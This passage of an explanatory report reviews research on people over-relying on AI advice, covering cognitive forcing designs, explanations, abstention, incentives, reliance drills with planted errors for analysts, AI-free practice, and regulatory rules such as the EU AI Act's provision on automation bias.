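| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them and saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw its advice immediately. The forcing groups seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. They also found their designs more complex to use. The three designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a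 short wait.

Later tests have had mixed results. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those who could try each puzzle before getting help from ChatGPT got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for those who had its help from the start. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and the first group consulted it about twice as often. The experiment shows that a first attempt can lead people to use good advice more, but it provides little evidence on whether they would catch bad advice.

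*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. *To Trust or to Think* similarly found a clear benefit only for people who enjoy such thinking.

Professionals can also follow advice after forming their own view. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, whether that made them better or worse. However, the experts had made their first estimates at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. An analyst with her own forecast still on the screen might change it less.

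Cognitive forcing may need a different form for AI agents, which often present a plan before they carry out a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One prompt asked about the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a key step changed. People given the assumptions prompt accepted fewer faulty drafts than those given the other prompt, but neither group differed measurably from people with no prompt. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate reviews than no prompt, so its benefit is doubtful. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination did not measurably reduce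 over-reliance either.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An AI's explanation of its answer could help an analyst find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

An analyst will probably find a link from each figure to the relevant line of a filing more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the forecast is sound. If she has 40 figures to check, and each takes 20 seconds with a link and five minutes without one, the links cut the work from more than three hours to about 13 minutes.

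Links to sources do not reveal information that the tool left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a missing precedent. A reviewer can check for errors against the record but has to redo the research to find omissions. An analyst who follows every link in a summary could confirm every figure and still not learn that the company has lost its largest customer.

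### Explanations that aim to teach

Most tools give reasons only for their own answer. A contrastive explanation compares that answer with the one the user probably had in mind. For example, an analyst looking at a low profit forecast might read that she probably expects profit to rise with sales, but that the company's rents will rise faster.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. Participants did five cases alone, 14 under one of several conditions, and then five more alone. On the final test, those who had seen contrastive explanations scored 47%, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had received no AI help.

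This is the most encouraging result for preserving skill, because the researchers tested people without the tool. But the gain over ordinary explanations was less than half a question out of five, and the only test came immediately after the practice. The participants were also beginners learning about exercise, who differ from experienced analysts trying to keep a skill.

Neither kind of explanation reduced over-reliance, and people followed the AI's wrong suggestions 58% of the time with both. Deciding first did not help here either, as people who did so followed 59% of them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why the AI's answer was better than the participant's own may have been persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. These participants also felt less competent and less free to choose, which could make such a tool unpopular at work.

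### Tools that withhold advice

A tool can also abstain, giving no advice when its confidence is low. This could remove some bad advice, and it leaves part of the work to the analyst.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an answer each time before the AI responded. For about half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

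Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The confident group may have found the advice less tiring when it came less often. Another possible explanation is that the AI in the comparison group annoyed people by twice recommending an alternative even when they had already chosen well.

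The AI in the experiment never gave bad advice, so the results do not show whether abstention helps people catch errors. Abstention could make them less careful. Suppose a tool makes ten errors and an analyst catches six, so four get through. If abstention removes five of the errors, but the analyst then trusts the tool more and catches only one of the other five, four still get through. The firm also loses any good advice the tool withholds.

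### Incentives and feedback

Shaw and Nave tested incentives and feedback together in their last experiment on cognitive surrender. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. The others received no incentives or feedback.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
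| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved puzzles when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved a puzzle without access to the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given incentives and feedback became better at telling good advice from bad, whereas the forcing designs seem to have made people reject more of both. But those given incentives and feedback also solved many more puzzles alone, so much of the improvement probably came from trying harder. Wrong advice still lowered the share of correct answers, by about 12 percentage points without incentives and feedback and by about 19 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

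The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Investment firms already pay for results, but they can seldom tell an analyst within seconds whether she was right. They could give quick feedback on whether she copied a figure correctly or missed a warning in a filing. But someone would first have to establish the right answers, and an analyst may concentrate on whatever the firm can score.

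### Reliance drills

A firm can test whether its staff catch an AI's errors by deliberately planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare this to the fake scam emails companies send to test employees. They propose that a firm choose the errors, assess the risks, run the drill, look for unintended harm and then help people who relied on the AI too much. They also designed a trial with about 150 medical students but did not run it, so the paper provides no evidence that drills reduce over-reliance.

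Suppose an equity research team has 12 analysts, each of whom reviews about 200 AI summaries of company filings a quarter. A drill could work as follows:

1. **Plant an error in one summary in 50.** Each analyst receives four a quarter, which makes 48 for the team. Three are wrong figures, such as a number from an earlier quarter, a year-to-date total in place of a quarterly one, or another company's revenue. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used errors like these to test AI reviewers. The fourth is an omission, such as a missing paragraph about a lost customer.
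2. **Record what each analyst does.** The system logs whether she reports the error before approving the summary, whether she opened the filing, how long she took, and how often she reports an error in a correct summary.
3. **Find out what the analysts can catch when they are looking.** In a separate practice session, the team reviews 48 similar errors, knowing that some summaries contain mistakes.
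4. **Reveal each error as soon as the analyst approves or rejects the summary**, and replace it with the correct version.

If the team catches 90% of the errors in the practice session but only 60% in normal work, the analysts can find the errors but are not checking closely enough. A gap of about 20 points would be two standard errors, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between any two of an analyst's results, so a gap of 30 points should worry the firm. If the team catches only 60% in both settings, the analysts may lack the skill, or the errors may be too subtle. The firm should look at omissions separately, because an analyst can find them only by reading the filing.

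Four errors are too few to judge one person. Hunter and colleagues would flag anyone who misses one as potentially over-reliant, but an analyst who catches 80% of errors has a 59% chance of missing at least one of the four. On average, this rule would flag seven of 12 such analysts every quarter.

Planted errors must not reach clients or trades. The system should stop anyone from exporting or forwarding a planted summary, and keep its figures out of shared spreadsheets and trading software. Someone outside the team should hold a list of the errors and be able to cancel the drill immediately. But an analyst might still mention a false figure to a portfolio manager by phone before the system reveals that it is false. The team should therefore practise on past filings in a separate system when the drill involves a company the firm is about to trade, and on days when companies report results.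 Hunter and colleagues likewise recommend a separate test environment where decisions are urgent or hard to reverse, though people may check more carefully there than in their real work.

Drills that plant errors in the tool's summaries could make analysts check more than usual. If the tool makes one error in every 100 summaries, planting two more errors triples the number analysts see. Staff may also become anxious, reject good advice or switch to chat assistants that the firm does not monitor.

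### Regular work without AI

Practising without AI is the most direct way to keep a skill in use. Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take manual control for part of each shift. Similarly, an analyst could forecast one company in 20 without AI each quarter and compare her forecast with the reported result. A colleague could publish a forecast for the same company with the tool's help, so that clients wouldn't get a worse one. The main drawback would be the extra work.

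None of the experiments on investment judgement described so far randomly assigned professionals to work regularly without AI, so the value of this practice for them is unproven. The Polish endoscopists were still doing some procedures without AI when their unaided detection rate fell, so if AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Practice may help more if people learn what they got wrong. In the exercise experiment, the group without AI did 24 cases alone but scored only 32% on the last five, close to the 30% that unaided people had averaged in the researchers' preliminary studies. Those participants were learning a new task, though, whereas an experienced analyst is trying to keep a skill. A firm could test the idea by randomly assigning teams to AI-free practice with feedback, the same practice without feedback, or no practice, and comparing their unaided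 scores after a year.

### What regulators ask of firms

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits and detect problems. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

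This provision does not cover most investment tools. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not investment research, trading or portfolio management, so a model that forecasts a company's earnings is generally outside its scope. A system that evaluates employees' performance can also count as high-risk, so a firm that uses AI to score its analysts in a reliance drill would need to check whether that system qualifies.

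Even the uses listed in Annex III of the Act now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment that extended the deadline took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rule may do little to reduce automation bias even when it applies. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Consistent with this, Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

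Securities regulators have mostly relied on general duties of supervision. In 2021, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, recommended that firms make designated senior managers responsible for AI, monitor their algorithms continuously and employ people with the skills to oversee them. Britain's FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that hold senior managers accountable. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules, including those on supervision, apply to their use of generative AI. These statements hold people responsible for AI's output but do not set a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch.

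Requiring a person to approve every output does not ensure that their review improves it. The German bankers had the final say over their recommendations, but there was no sign that they improved on the model's. The research team in the drill could approve all its summaries as required and still miss four of every ten errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the team had reviewed every summary, while an experiment with planted errors would show how many the team had missed.
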